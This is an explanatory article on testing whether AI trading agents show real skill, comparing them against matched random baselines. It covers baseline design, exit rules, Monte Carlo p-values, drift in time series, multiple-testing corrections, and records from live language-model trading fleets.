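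| Stock | Agent's return | Random baseline | Buy-and-hold | Agent's Sharpe ratio | Baseline's Sharpe ratio | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 168% | 14% | 31% | 2.00 | 0.53 | yes |
| Pepsi | 63% | 6% | 12% | 1.43 | 0.33 | no |
| Tencent | 62% | 10% | 18% | 1.14 | 0.29 | yes |
| HSBC | 57% | 29% | 62% | 2.41 | 1.18 | yes |
| Netflix | 31% | 24% | 62% | 1.90 | 0.75 | no |
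| Petrobras | 9% | 26% | 47% | 1.54 | 0.86 | no |
| Toyota | 6% | 40% | 87% | 1.28 | 1.18 | yes |
| Exxon Mobil | 3% | 18% | 46% | 1.55 | 0.91 | no |
| InfuSystem | 2% | 7% | 9% | 0.90 | 0.30 | yes |
| Airbus | 1% | 28% | 66% | 1.39 | 1.66 | yes |

The agent had a higher return than the baseline on five stocks and a higher Sharpe ratio on nine. Chen and Kawashima take the six significant differences as confirmation that the results do not come from random trading. Three of the six are hard to accept because the sign of the test statistic indicates that the agent did better on Toyota, Airbus and InfuSystem, yet it earned less than the baseline on all three. For Airbus, the statistic is −0.20 with a p-value of 0.045, but a statistic that close to zero would normally give a p-value above 0.8. The agent had both a higher return and a significant test result in its favour only on Apple, HSBC and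 Tencent.

The baseline is flawed because it uses a single switching probability for both entering and leaving the market. When the agent can only be long or flat, the baseline therefore holds the asset half the time, whatever the agent did. The results fit this: the baseline earned 49% as much as buy-and-hold on average, with a range from 38% to 73%. But the PPO agent often stayed out of the market for long periods.

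Suppose an agent holds each position for 10 days and then stays flat for 30, so it is in the market 25% of the time. The single-probability baseline is in the market 50% of the time and makes twice as many trades. If the market rises 12% over the test, this baseline earns about 6%, while one with the right exposure earns about 3%. An agent that earned 4% would lose to the single-probability baseline but beat the one with the right exposure. In a falling market, the agent looks better than it should, because the single-probability baseline spends too much time holding a losing asset.

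All ten stocks in the PPO study rose, so the baseline's extra exposure probably made it harder to beat. The agent's lower earnings than the baseline on five of the stocks are therefore weak evidence that it lacked skill. Alpha Architect (2019), an investment firm's blog, similarly warns that baselines signaling "buy" or "sell" on a fair coin flip can give wrong results for market-timing strategies when the market has a long-term upward trend.

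Turnover, the amount traded relative to the size of the portfolio, did not match either. A baseline that moves all its money with probability 1/D each day trades an average of 1/D of the portfolio per day. For Netflix, with a mean holding time of 14 days, that is about 0.07 a day, compared with 0.009 for the agent. By the same calculation, the baseline traded three to nine times as much as the agent on every stock, assuming it always took full positions. The agent scaled its positions to the strength of its signals and to how much prices were moving, so many of its trades were small.

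The baseline for a long-or-flat agent needs two probabilities. In the example, it should leave the market with probability 1/10 a day and enter it with probability 1/30, which puts it in the market 10/(10 + 30) = 25% of the time. If the agent also goes short, the baseline needs separate rates for long and short spells. Random switching matches the agent's exposure only on average. In a 250-day test, a copy would typically spend between about 15% and 35% of the time in the market, so differences in exposure would account for part of the spread in the copies' scores. The evaluator can discard copies whose exposure is far from the agent's, or re-place the agent's own trades instead, which keeps the share of time in the market exactly the same.

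A baseline that enters at random times can also close trades the way the agent does. *Hidden Order in Trades Predicts the Size of Price Moves* (2025) tests a rule whose gains and losses differ in size by design. In 10,000 trials that kept this payoff structure but entered at random times, the average profit was 137 basis points, against 1,126 for the rule, so about 12% of the rule's profit did not depend on when it entered.

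### Copying turnover and style

Many agents hold dozens or hundreds of assets and adjust the amounts, so their records contain no clear entries and exits. For such an agent, a copy can start from the agent's previous portfolio and change it at random, by as much as the agent usually does.

Scholl, Mahfouz and colleagues (2025) built three baselines of this kind in *Learning to Manage Investment Portfolios beyond Simple Utility Functions*. They trained a neural network to predict what fund managers will hold, using more than 120,000 portfolio records from 1,436 US equity funds, and tested it on data from 2020 to 2024. The errors measure how far a predicted portfolio is from the real one, not profit.

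The Zero-Trade baseline predicts that the fund will keep its previous holdings. The Turnover-Matched Random baseline changes the holdings at random, scaled to the fund's historical turnover. The Factor-Tilt Matched baseline starts from those random trades and tries to find a portfolio whose tilts toward the market, small companies, cheap companies and recent winners are within 10% of the fund's own. It uses rejection sampling, which means drawing random candidates and discarding those that miss the target.

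| Method | Error in the whole portfolio | Error in the number of stocks | Error in concentration | Error in turnover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-Trade | 0.063 | 23 | 0.0072 | 0.17 |
| Turnover-Matched Random | 0.068 | 34 | 0.0095 | 0.04 |
| Factor-Tilt Matched | 0.144 | 31 | 0.0064 | 1.28 |
| Trained network | 0.061 | 15 | 0.0047 | 0.55 |

Lower scores are better on every measure. A second network, trained to tell real portfolios from generated ones, measures the error in the whole portfolio. On that measure, the network being tested barely beats Zero-Trade, which assumes that nothing changes, because funds alter their holdings slowly. Its clearest gains are in predicting the number of stocks and how concentrated the portfolio is, but it predicts turnover worse than Zero-Trade does.

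The Factor-Tilt Matched baseline shows what can go wrong when copies must match several features at once. Scholl and colleagues describe it as controlling for both turnover and tilts, yet its turnover error is 1.28, about 30 times that of the baseline that matches turnover alone. Turnover here is the sum of the absolute changes in all the weights, so replacing the whole portfolio counts as 2. The Zero-Trade baseline never trades, so its error of 0.17 is the funds' own average turnover. An error of 1.28 therefore implies that the tilt-matched copies traded roughly eight times as much as the funds. Discarding candidates would not cause this, because every candidate starts with the right turnover. The procedure probably kept changing the portfolio until the tilts fitted.

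The tilt matching was also only partial. Real funds' tilts drifted by 0.13 per period on average, the copies' by about twice that, and those of unconstrained random traders by 1.34. An evaluator who matches several features should therefore measure each one again on the finished copies before using them.

Pure rejection sampling has a different weakness in that it discards almost every candidate. If a random candidate has an independent one-in-ten chance of matching each of four tilts, on average one in 10,000 passes. For this reason, Portfolio Optimizer calls the method unreasonable under realistic constraints. If every constraint is a simple limit on weights or sums of weights, it recommends a random walk that moves from one permitted portfolio to another. For harder constraints, such as a cap on the number of assets, it suggests starting from a random portfolio and using a search program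 to reduce the violations to zero. That search does not make every permitted portfolio equally likely, so the baseline may favour some kinds of portfolio.

### Changing the asset or removing trades

The copies so far change when the agent trades or how much. To test selection skill, an evaluator can keep the day and direction of each trade and change the asset. Wang replaced the stock in each of the language models' decisions with a random one from the same sector. The covariance identity applies here too, with the average taken over stocks instead of days. Suppose five stocks return +3, +2, +1, 0 and −1% on a day and the agent buys the best one. A copy that buys one of the five at random earns the group's average return of 1% on average, so the other 2 points of the agent's 3% come from its choice.

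The way the evaluator draws replacement stocks affects the result. If each stock is equally likely, the copies hold more small companies than the market does, and Portfolio Optimizer cites research showing that random portfolios pick up unintended tilts toward small and cheap companies. Ronald Surz, an early advocate of the method, therefore wants stocks drawn in proportion to their market value. Others reply that equal chances better model an unskilled manager, who would choose blindly. For an agent that trades mainly large companies, drawing by market value gives the closer match because it keeps the focus on large companies that the agent had before it chose among them.

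Evaluators can also test a filter that removes some of an agent's trades. *AStockArena* (2026), a benchmark of trading agents, audits the agents' trades and replays the accounts without the trades it rejects. As a control, it removes the same number of buys and sells from each model at random, and repeats this 1,000 times. One version of the audit raised the average cumulative return of the 12 active models by 8.9 points. Random removal raised it by 5.3 points on average, with 95% of the repetitions between −0.1 and +11.3. More than half of the apparent benefit therefore came from trading less, and chance could easily have produced the rest. The audit did beat random removal on the ratio of return to largest fall, with a p-value of 0.040 after correction for testing several measures.

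### Origins in finance

These methods are older than AI trading agents. Burns Statistics' *Random Portfolios* (2009) traces the idea back at least to Chicago in 1965. According to Portfolio Optimizer, Surz proposed in 1994 that a fund manager be judged against thousands of random portfolios drawn from the same assets under the same constraints. Strashny's *Trading system evaluation based on past performance* (2002) is closer to today's matched baselines. Its test checks whether a system is trading at random, controlling for prices during the test period and for the characteristics of the system's own trades.

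Burns (2004), in *Performance Measurement via Random Portfolios*, argued that random portfolios measure investment skill better than the usual comparison with an index. Burns (2006), in *Random Portfolios for Evaluating Trading Strategies*, compared each run of a strategy with matching random runs that have no skill by construction. The comparison shows when the strategy worked, so a trader can use it to monitor a live portfolio.

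The often-cited *Foundations of Technical Analysis* (2000) does not contain the test that re-places trades at random, although Robot Wealth credits the paper with it. Lo, Mamaysky and Wang wrote a program to find ten chart patterns, such as the "head and shoulders", in the prices of several hundred US stocks from 1962 to 1996. They compared the one-day returns that followed a pattern with ordinary one-day returns. Their simulations drew daily returns at random, 1,000 times for each sample size, to check that their statistical test behaved as theory predicts, and did not place random trades with a matched count or holding time.

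A footnote in the paper describes a more closely related test, by Kevin Chang and Carol Osler, of a trading rule for currencies. They kept the rule unchanged and drew past returns in random order to create artificial price histories, then compared the rule's real profits with its profits on those histories. The rule passed for two of six currencies, the yen and the Deutsche mark. This method takes little computing for a simple rule, but with a language model the evaluator would have to run the agent again on every artificial history. A matched baseline needs only the log of one run.

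## Which parts of the agent's behaviour should the baseline copy?

A baseline can copy many features from the log of a run, including how often the agent acted, what it acted on, how much it staked and how long it held. Each copied feature removes one possible skill from the test. For example, if the random copies hold cash on the same days as the agent, the agent gets no credit or blame for its choice of days. An evaluator should therefore decide which skill to test before choosing which features to copy.

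| Skill tested | What the copies keep | What the copies randomise |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Number of trades, assets, directions, sizes and exit rules | Opening dates |
| Selection | Dates, directions and sizes | Assets |
| Sizing | Assets, directions and dates | Which trade gets which size |
| Exits | Assets, directions, sizes and opening dates | Closing dates |
| Deciding how often to act | Mix of assets, directions, sizes and exit rules | Number of trades, and so their dates |

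The last row also tests timing, because changing the number of trades changes their dates. To isolate the decision about how often to act, an evaluator can compare random agents that trade at the agent's rate with random agents that trade at lower rates, including zero.

Copying one more feature can change the result. Wang kept each run's daily portfolio weights and replaced every holding with a random stock, 200 times per run. When the replacements came from the same sector, the agents' returns ranked at the 48th percentile on average (50 would indicate no skill). When the replacements could come from any sector, the agents ranked at the 55th, because their choice of sectors then affected the rank. Both sets of copies repeated the agents' sales near the bottom of the 2020 crash, so the timing of those sales didn't lower either rank.

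Evaluators can also change one feature of an agent's behaviour without randomising it. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) delayed its agents' actions by several days, which changes only how fresh each decision is. The delays lowered performance, which supports the claim that fresh decisions did better than stale ones. The paper goes further and concludes that the agents were not guessing at random. But an agent whose fresh decisions lose 2% and whose stale ones lose 3% would pass the same test, even if random trades broke even.

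### Skills that depend on each other

An agent may pick good stocks only because it buys them on the right days. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a design that can detect this. It studies agents that read documents to answer a research question, and tests how much the evidence an agent reads depends on which documents it picks and when it stops. The researchers ran all four combinations of two ways of picking (the agent's choice or uniformly random) and two ways of stopping (the agent's choice or a fixed number of rounds) on the same questions.

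The outcome they measured was which side the evidence favoured, but the design also works for trading returns. Suppose an evaluator runs these four combinations:

| | Random dates | Agent's dates |
|---|---|---|
| Random assets | 0% | 2% |
| Agent's assets | 1% | 6% |

The agent's assets add 1 point on their own and its dates add 2, so the other 3 of its 6 points come from combining them. An evaluator whose baseline copies the dates credits selection with 6 − 2 = 4 points, while one whose baseline copies the assets credits timing with 6 − 1 = 5. These add up to 9, more than the agent earned, because both include the 3 points that need both skills.

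### Copying too much

Doing little can be the right decision, but a baseline that copies an agent's inactivity hides the benefit of that decision. Arora and Malpani also tested a simple rule that trades when a price moves far from its recent average. In the college football episode, where the language model lost money, the rule made no trades and lost nothing. A baseline that copies the rule's action frequency makes no trades either, so the two tie at zero. The same problem arises when an agent keeps most of its money out of a falling market, as Wang's did in 2022. If the market falls 20% and the agent is 25% invested, it loses about 5%, and so does a baseline that invests the same share.

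Some evidence suggests that restraint helps trading agents. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* reports that, in a comparison of prompts, one urging restraint scored 0.52 points better (uncertainty range 0.16 to 0.97) and led to the fewest interventions. More intervention went with lower scores (correlation −0.72). The paper calls the result provisional because its researchers have had to retract similar findings. If it holds, a test that matches each agent's action frequency would miss much of the prompt's benefit.

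An agent's restraint may be only a habit that happened to suit the market, and so deserve no credit. An agent that always holds half its money in cash looks wise whenever prices fall. Naja, Odtallah and colleagues (2026), in *The Control Layer Behind Rule-Following Agents Trading Across Market Conditions*, give a case where the log helps to distinguish skilled restraint from such a habit. They published the record of four agents that traded mostly cryptocurrencies from February to August 2026. About 82% of the 2,627 positions were simulated against live prices, and the rest were real orders.

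One of the four, Agent-2, sold short in 76% of its trades and earned 0.84% per trade after fees. Bitcoin fell 29% from its peak during the period before recovering. The agent sold short in 86% of its trades after a week in which Bitcoin fell and in 66% after a week in which it rose. Since it mostly sold short in both cases, most of the bias looks like habit. Comparing the agent with copies that sell short 76% of the time at random dates removes the effect of that habit, and still tests whether the agent was right to short more at some times than at others. The period included only one large fall and one recovery, so the 178 trades provide at most one or two pieces of evidence about the habit itself.

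The model also loses no credit when the baseline copies a feature that someone else chose. In the newer of the two fleets in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*, users set a slider for risk tolerance, and each step up raised the agent's leverage (the size of its position relative to the money behind it) by about 0.4. In the older fleet, a slider for trading activity limited how often agents traded, even when users' written instructions urged them to trade more. Copying leverage in the newer fleet, or trading frequency in the older one, mostly removes the effect of users' decisions from the test.

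Some features of an agent's behaviour vary too little to test by shuffling. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) replayed 119 trading days with Claude Haiku 4.5 advising on how much of a stock portfolio to keep in cash. The advice led to a 5% reserve on nearly every date, so shuffling the reserves among the dates would have changed almost nothing. The researchers instead compared the advice with a constant 5% reserve, which earned about as much without any calls to the model. They found no sign of skill in varying the reserve. This comparison can't show whether 5% was a good level, because the baseline copies it.

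### Copying too little

A baseline that copies too little of the agent's behaviour can be more or less active than the agent, and that difference can decide the result. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak et al., 2026) tested a critic, a small language model that watches an agent work and steps in when it predicts failure. In this experiment, the critic stepped in by undoing the agent's last action and letting the agent try again. The agent, built on Qwen-3-8B, answered questions that require facts from several articles. The paper compared the critic with simpler ways of deciding when to step in.

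| When the system undoes an action | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At the critic's rate, without its predictions | 49.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure | 51.0% |
| Only after the fifth step | 53.0% |

The critic beats the baseline that steps in half the time by 9.3 points, but beats the one that copies the critic's rate by only 2.0. An evaluator who had picked the 50% baseline would have credited the critic with more than four times as much skill. The same error in the other direction made the random agent in Arora and Malpani's benchmark look better than it was, because it traded so little that it lost little.

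A baseline that matched the timing of the critic's interventions, as well as their frequency, might remove even the 2 points. Nearly all the harm from interventions came in the agent's first two steps, when it was often about to give a correct answer. The rule that waited until after the fifth step predicted nothing, yet it did better than the critic. A critic that required more confidence before stepping in scored 54.0%, only 1 point above that rule.

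### Holding time is partly a result

Traders who build matched baselines often copy holding times. *Comparing Trading Strategies Against Fair Benchmarks*, a guide from the trading software company LuxAlgo, suggests random entries that preserve a strategy's number of trades and distribution of holding times. This would be sound if the agent chose each holding time in advance. But many agents trade with a stop-loss, an order that closes a position once it has lost a set amount, and a profit target, which closes it after a set gain, so how long they hold a position depends on how the price moves.

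All four agents in Naja and colleagues' published record typically held winning trades longer than losing ones. Naja and colleagues attribute this to the exit rules, which use stops to close losing trades, and targets and trailing stops (stops that follow the price as it moves in the agent's favour) to manage winning ones.

A short calculation shows that the pattern needs no skill. Suppose a price wanders with no trend, and the target is k times as far away as the stop. On average, the trades that reach the target then last longer than those that reach the stop by a factor of

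k(k + 2) / (2k + 1)

For a target 2.5 times as far away as the stop, this factor is 2.5 × 4.5 / 6, or about 1.9. The table shows it next to the record.

| Agent | Typical winner | Typical loser | Ratio | Ratio with no skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-1 | 4.6 hours | 2.2 hours | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| Agent-2 | 69 hours | 51 hours | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Agent-3 | 5.2 hours | 3.6 hours | 1.4 | 1.9 |
| Agent-4 | 5.2 hours | 4.8 hours | 1.1 | 1.6 |

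The last column uses each agent's median ratio of target to stop. It is only a rough guide because trailing stops and partial sales closed many trades before they reached the target.

Copying these holding times gives the baseline information about how the trades turned out. Suppose an asset rises steadily by 0.1% an hour, and an agent picks long or short by coin flip, with a stop at 0.2% and a target at 0.4%. Each long trade reaches its target after four hours, and each short trade hits its stop after two, so the agent averages (0.4 − 0.2) / 2 = 0.1% per trade before costs. Random copies that keep each trade's direction and length also average 0.1%, although they have no stops or targets. They profit because their long positions last twice as long as their short ones, a difference that comes only from how the original trades ended. If every copy lasted three hours instead, the copies would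 earn nothing on average.

An evaluator who sees the agent tie with the first set of copies might conclude that its exits are worthless, even though those exits produced all the profit. In a market that moves less smoothly, the copies can also lose more than 0.2% on a trade, because nothing closes their trades early. They are therefore a poor baseline for measures such as the largest fall from a peak.

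*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* calls any analysis of the trades an agent happened to take "post-treatment", meaning that the data already contain effects of the agent's own choices, and accepts such analysis only as description. Even the number of trades can depend partly on how earlier trades turned out. Naja and colleagues' agents could hold at most five positions at a time, so an agent whose trades soon hit their stops would have room for new ones sooner.

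### Giving the baseline the same exit rules

The remedy is to copy the exit rules instead of the holding times they produced. The evaluator takes a trade from the log, keeps its asset, direction, size and the distances to its stop and target, and opens it at a random time. The evaluator then follows the real prices until one of the rules closes the trade. In the example of the steadily rising asset, these copies earn 0.1% per trade, the same as the agent, so the agent's entry timing added nothing. Copies with a fixed three-hour length earn zero, so the exit rules added 0.1%.

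Copying the exit rules works best when software applies them mechanically, but even then the log may contain exceptions. For 13 days in August 2026, a configuration change stopped Naja and colleagues' system from carrying out stops and targets. Maintenance jobs and other outside events closed some positions at other times. Agent-3's 26 trades that closed in such ways gained an average of 0.40% each, while the 323 closed by its own rules lost an average of 0.002%. Its small overall profit therefore came from exits outside its rules. Copies that always follow the rules can't reproduce this, so the evaluator should either apply the same outage to them or drop the affected trades for both the agent and its copies.

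If a model decides for itself when to sell, the baseline has no exit rule to copy. The evaluator could ask the model to manage the copies' positions, which is expensive, or estimate from the log how likely it is to sell at a given gain or loss. The agent's skill at exiting is then also worth testing separately, by keeping its entries and replacing its exits with a fixed rule. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* did this with a stop at 2% and a target at 4%. The fixed rule earned 39 basis points more per position than the agents' own exits, with an uncertainty range of 21 to 57. About 60% of the gain came from avoiding liquidations, in which the exchange closes a position because the money backing it has run out. Copies with the agents' own holding times would have hidden much of this weakness, because they would have inherited the timing of the poor exits.

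The same paper warns that counting only closed positions leaves out half of the fleet's trades and distorts the comparison if either the agent or the baseline holds positions for longer. Valuing positions still open when the test ends at the last price, for both, avoids the problem.

### Why a report needs both baselines

Once the evaluator has settled which features to copy, the agent's margin over inaction splits, as it did roughly for Arora and Malpani's language model, into the value of that much activity (matched − do-nothing) and the value of choosing it well (agent − matched). Suppose an agent makes 100 round trips (a purchase and a sale each) in a flat market, at a cost of 0.1% per round trip. Doing nothing returns 0, and the matched baseline about −10%. If the agent returns −8%, the split is

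−8 = −10 + 2

The agent beats its matched baseline but still should not have traded, because its choices earned 0.02% per round trip, a fifth of the trading cost. Randomly skipping half the trades would only halve the loss. To make money, the agent would have to recognise its best trades in advance and skip the rest.

The critic tested by Vasudev and colleagues shows the same pattern outside finance. It scored 51.0%, 6 points below the 57.0% for never stepping in. Stepping in that often lost 8 points, and choosing when to do it gained back 2. The 2-point gain is uncertain because the same critic with the same settings averaged 54.7% over three runs in the main experiment, though that is also below 57%. The critic predicted failure well, giving a failing run a higher risk score than a successful one about 94% of the time in a separate test. Stepping in was harmful because it disrupted runs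 that would have succeeded.

Vasudev and colleagues give a formula for when the exchange is worthwhile:

change in success rate = p·r − (1 − p)·d

In the formula, p is the share of tasks the agent fails on its own, r is the share of those failures that stepping in repairs, and d is the share of successes that stepping in spoils. In a pilot on simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time, and stepping in repaired 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes. The formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56, a gain of about 4.5 percentage points. Stepping in helped overall because the agent had few successes to spoil.

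Agent-1 in the trading record may be another case where the agent's choices were useful but earned less than the trading fees. It lost 0.043% per trade on 1,507 trades after a round-trip fee of 0.09%, so it gained 0.047% before the fee. Naja and colleagues did not run a matched baseline, but if random trades with the same exits had broken even before the fee, the agent's choices would have recovered about half of the fee. Some of that gain may instead have come from the market, because 58% of the agent's trades were short in a period that included a large fall.

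The two parts can also have opposite signs. For example, an agent can make money in a rising market but less than its exposure alone would have earned. Someone who compared it only with cash would credit the agent with a gain that its choices had reduced.

An agent's margin over doing nothing is split between the value of activity and good choice, and the split depends on what the matched baseline copies. If Agent-2's baseline is short in half of its trades, the agent's gain from leaning short counts as good choice. If the baseline is short in 76% of them, most of that gain counts as the value of activity. The total margin is the same either way. A report should therefore give the agent's score beside both the do-nothing and matched baselines, and list the features that the matched one copies.

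## When is beating a matched baseline more than luck?

The critic that Vasudev and colleagues tested beat random interventions made at the same rate by 2 points, and a gap that small may be luck. To check, an evaluator ranks the agent among its random copies and converts the rank into a p-value. The p-value is only as reliable as the copies, and even a sound test will usually miss real skill if the record is short.

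### From rank to p-value

The p-value introduced earlier is (n + 1) / (N + 1), where n of the N copies did at least as well as the agent. To see why it works, suppose an evaluator makes 199 copies of an agent with no skill. The agent's schedule is then one of 200 schedules of the same kind and is equally likely to take any rank. It has a 10 in 200 chance of reaching the top ten, where the p-value is 5% or less, so a p-value that low turns up 5% of the time, as it should. The smallest possible value is 1 / (N + 1), which is 0.5% with 199 copies and 0.1% with 999.

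Statisticians call this a Monte Carlo p-value because it relies on random draws. *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) warns that many published programs leave out the added 1s, which understates the p-value by about 1 divided by the number of copies. Some programs can then report a p-value of exactly zero, which passes any correction for multiple tests.

The draws also add noise to the p-value. If the true p-value is 5%, a test with 1,000 copies will usually give one between 3.6% and 6.4%, and a test with 10,000 copies one between 4.6% and 5.4%. Drawing more copies stops helping when few distinct schedules exist, as in the eight-day example. A test that uses every circular shift of a series, like the one in *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), cannot give a p-value below 0.4% for a year of 250 trading days.

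### Were the shuffled schedules equally likely?

The ranking argument assumes that, without skill, the agent's real schedule was no more likely than any of the reshuffled ones, a property called exchangeability. *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series* (Harris, 2020) shows that a test based on time shifts can keep its promised error rate if at least one of the two series is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour stays the same over time. For a trading agent, the two series are its positions and the market's returns, and both may drift.

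Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often a shuffle test wrongly finds influence when both series drift. They trained game-playing agents in separate runs, so no agent could influence another. They then tested whether one agent's moves helped predict another's next move, compared with 200 shuffled versions of those moves. A sound test would wrongly find influence in about 5% of pairs. The table gives the actual rates for 2,000 pairs in each of two games.

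| How the copies are made | Social dilemma | Coordination game |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the whole series | 100% | 99.95% |
| Shift the whole series in a circle | 100% | 98.2% |
| Discard the first two thirds, then shuffle | 3.05% | 11.8% |
| Shuffle only within 32 blocks of time | 5.25% | 5.50% |

The agents' training caused the failure. Each agent tried random moves often at first and rarely later, so its habits drifted over the run. Shuffling or shifting one series broke the match between the two drifts, so the real pair looked more closely linked than its altered copies. Giving every agent its own rate of drift did not help.

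The same thing can happen to a trading agent. Suppose a market falls 0.1% a day for 100 days and then rises 0.1% a day for 100 days. An agent keeps 20% of its money in the market for the first half and 80% for the second, because its operator raises the limit after a trial period. Without compounding, it earns 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 10 = 6%. Every other circular shift of its schedule earns less, so it ranks first of 200, with a p-value of 0.5%, even though it predicted nothing. If the evaluator shuffles days only within each half, every shuffled schedule also earns 6%, and the agent no longer appears skilled.

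Shuffling within blocks can miss real skill, though. If the agent had raised its holding because it foresaw the turn, it would still only tie with the same copies. Papadopoulos and Psannis found the same weakness when a real influence changed slowly. The block method detected the influence in 43% of pairs, compared with 57.5% for discarding the early part of the run. The method also doesn't always keep the false positive rate at 5%. When they put four learning agents instead of one into the social dilemma, it flagged 9.8% of unconnected pairs.

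Drift can make an unskilled agent look skilled, but shifting an agent's actions too little in time can hide real skill, because the shifted copies keep some of it. Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026), in *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, looked for the effects of corporate actions in the accounts of 2,901 US companies over 31 quarters. Their score is the probability that the test ranks an action and account item that experts consider directly linked above a pair that they don't, so guessing would score about 0.5. The test scored 0.658 with the true dates, and still scored between 0.627 and 0.675 when the researchers moved every action by one quarter. The score fell to between 0.480 and 0.507 only when they moved the actions by five to eight quarters.

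The test looks for effects up to four quarters after each action, so it would still capture most of a real effect after a shift of one quarter. The researchers therefore used only shifts of at least five quarters in their main comparison. *Measuring the Arrow of Time* (2026) uses a minimum shift of 30 steps for the same reason. For a trading agent, a sensible minimum is the longest time it holds a position or its information stays useful.

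Setting a minimum shift reduces the number of shifts available. In a 250-day test with a minimum of 60 days in either direction, only 131 remain. For this reason, *Modeling and Interpreting Correlations, Null Distributions and Significance Levels in Neural Tracking* (2026), which is about matching brain recordings to sounds and other stimuli, finds circular shifts impractical for recordings shorter than a few minutes.

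### What two live fleets show about luck

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* has the most detailed record of luck in live trading agents. It covers two fleets run by the same laboratory.

| | DX Terminal Pro | DXAP |
|---|---|---|
| Period in 2026 | 26 February to 18 March | 8 June to 15 August |
| Agents | 3,505 | 500 to 599, of which 91 to 117 active at once |
| Market | 12 memecoins (cryptocurrencies based on jokes) | About 100 perpetuals (futures that never expire) |
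| Money | Users' own | Mostly simulated accounts of $10,000 at live prices |
| Activity | 7.5 million model calls, about 300,000 actions | 231,638 turns, 14,596 executed orders |

The median account in the first fleet ended with 49% of its starting value, and 16% finished in profit. Each trade cost 2.3% in fees. The researchers restated all fees at one rate, and on that basis the second fleet had lost $217,000 by 26 July. It would still have lost $148,000 without fees.

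The researchers compared the second fleet with human traders on the same exchange. Over four days in August, the agents made money on 41% of their round trips and the human traders on 50%. Both groups held positions for about two hours, but the agents went long more often (78% of entries against 60%) and used four to five times as much leverage. The gap could therefore come from exposure rather than poor choices.

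Four days is also very little evidence by the paper's own standard, which counts market days because counting positions separately made its uncertainty ranges about 2.5 times too narrow. A standard formula shows how little correlation this takes:

(factor by which the range is too narrow)² = 1 + (k − 1) × ρ

Here k is the number of positions opened on the same day and ρ is the correlation between their results. The fleet closed 6,400 positions in the 47 days to 24 July, about 136 a day. With 2.5² = 6.25 on the left side, ρ is only about 0.04. The 6,400 positions then carry as much information as roughly 1,000 independent ones. Adding agents would help little, because at that correlation even an unlimited number of positions opened on one day would carry no more information than 25 independent ones.

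When the researchers counted by day, none of the 8 trading styles, 6 prompt templates or 9 user groups they examined had an uncertainty range entirely above zero. They had twice claimed to have found the only profitable group, but withdrew both claims after checking which days each group had traded, because a group that happens to trade on good days looks skilled.

Two further checks measure luck directly. Agents with identical prompt templates ended about $3,500 apart, so the researchers treat any smaller gap between templates as noise. They also ran identical agents on schedules 15 minutes apart. In three such pairs, one agent made $21 and the other lost $88, one made $17 and the other lost $38, and one made $9 and the other lost $75.

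The researchers also tested the models' choices separately from how active they were. They captured 416 situations from the live system over seven days and replayed them to three models. On average, each model fell short of the best achievable result by roughly 264 basis points, and the three averages were within about one basis point of each other. In a second version with 280 cases, they removed the option of staying out of the market and repeated each case three times. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction between repeats in 35% of the cases, and the two Qwen 3.7 models did so in 90% to 95%. The choices ranked between 0.486 and 0.508 on a scale where 1 is the best available choice and 0.5 is chance.

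Forcing a choice works like a matched baseline because it makes the model and a random chooser equally active. It also gives the model no credit for knowing when not to trade. The replay tests models on saved situations from seven days, so it supports a finding of no visible selection skill over that week but doesn't settle whether the live agents have any. The fleet's own trades also suggest a lack of selection skill. Agents entered assets that had just risen more than 0.75% in an hour about 2.5 times as often as such chances came up. Their picks among these assets did 7.8 basis points worse than random picks over the next hour, with an uncertainty range of 1.2 to 14.6. An agent's rank in one period also had almost no relation to its rank in the next (correlation 0.018).

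### Many contestants and many attempts

Suppose m agents have no skill and each passes a test by luck with probability p. The chance that at least one of them passes is

1 − (1 − p)^m

If no agent has skill, a 5% threshold gives a 26% chance that at least one will pass by luck in a contest of six, such as Alpha Arena, where each model traded $10,000. The chance is 64% for 20 agents and 99.4% for 100. These figures assume that the agents' luck is independent. Agents that hold similar positions in one market tend to succeed or fail together, so at least one false pass is less likely, but false passes tend to come in groups. Several models beating the baseline in the same month may therefore be a single piece of luck.

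The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of agents, and it is safe whether or not the agents' luck is independent. For 20 agents, the threshold falls from 5% to 0.25%. An evaluator then needs at least 399 copies per agent, because with fewer, the smallest possible p-value is above the threshold and no agent can pass.

Testing one agent in many ways raises the same problem. The two-fleet record includes tests of 35 overlapping definitions of one trading signal. One definition gave a range above zero, which is about what chance would produce. The record also shows one p-value moving from 0.0067 to 0.19 and then to 0.0277 as data came in, so a person who stopped at the first or last reading would have announced a discovery. An evaluator avoids this by fixing the measure and the end date before the test begins.

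Picking the winner also inflates its score. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) describes this bias in language model leaderboards. Among equally able models, scores near the top tend to be too high and scores near the bottom too low. The same bias inflates the result when a developer tries hundreds of strategies and reports the best.

An evaluator can work out how good the best of many unskilled attempts should look and require the agent to beat that. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) does this for Sharpe ratios, using 139 days of test data and a log of 545 trials, some of which were not trading strategies. The best of 545 unskilled trials would on average score about 3.1 standard errors above zero. For 139 days, the standard error of a daily Sharpe ratio is about 0.085, so the threshold is a daily Sharpe ratio of 0.26, or about 4.1 annualized. No strategy in the study came close. The calculation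 only works if the log includes failed attempts, since leaving them out lowers the threshold.

Repeating the runs reduces the luck that comes from the model's own randomness. Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many runs a comparison of two coding agents needs:

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × σ / δ)²

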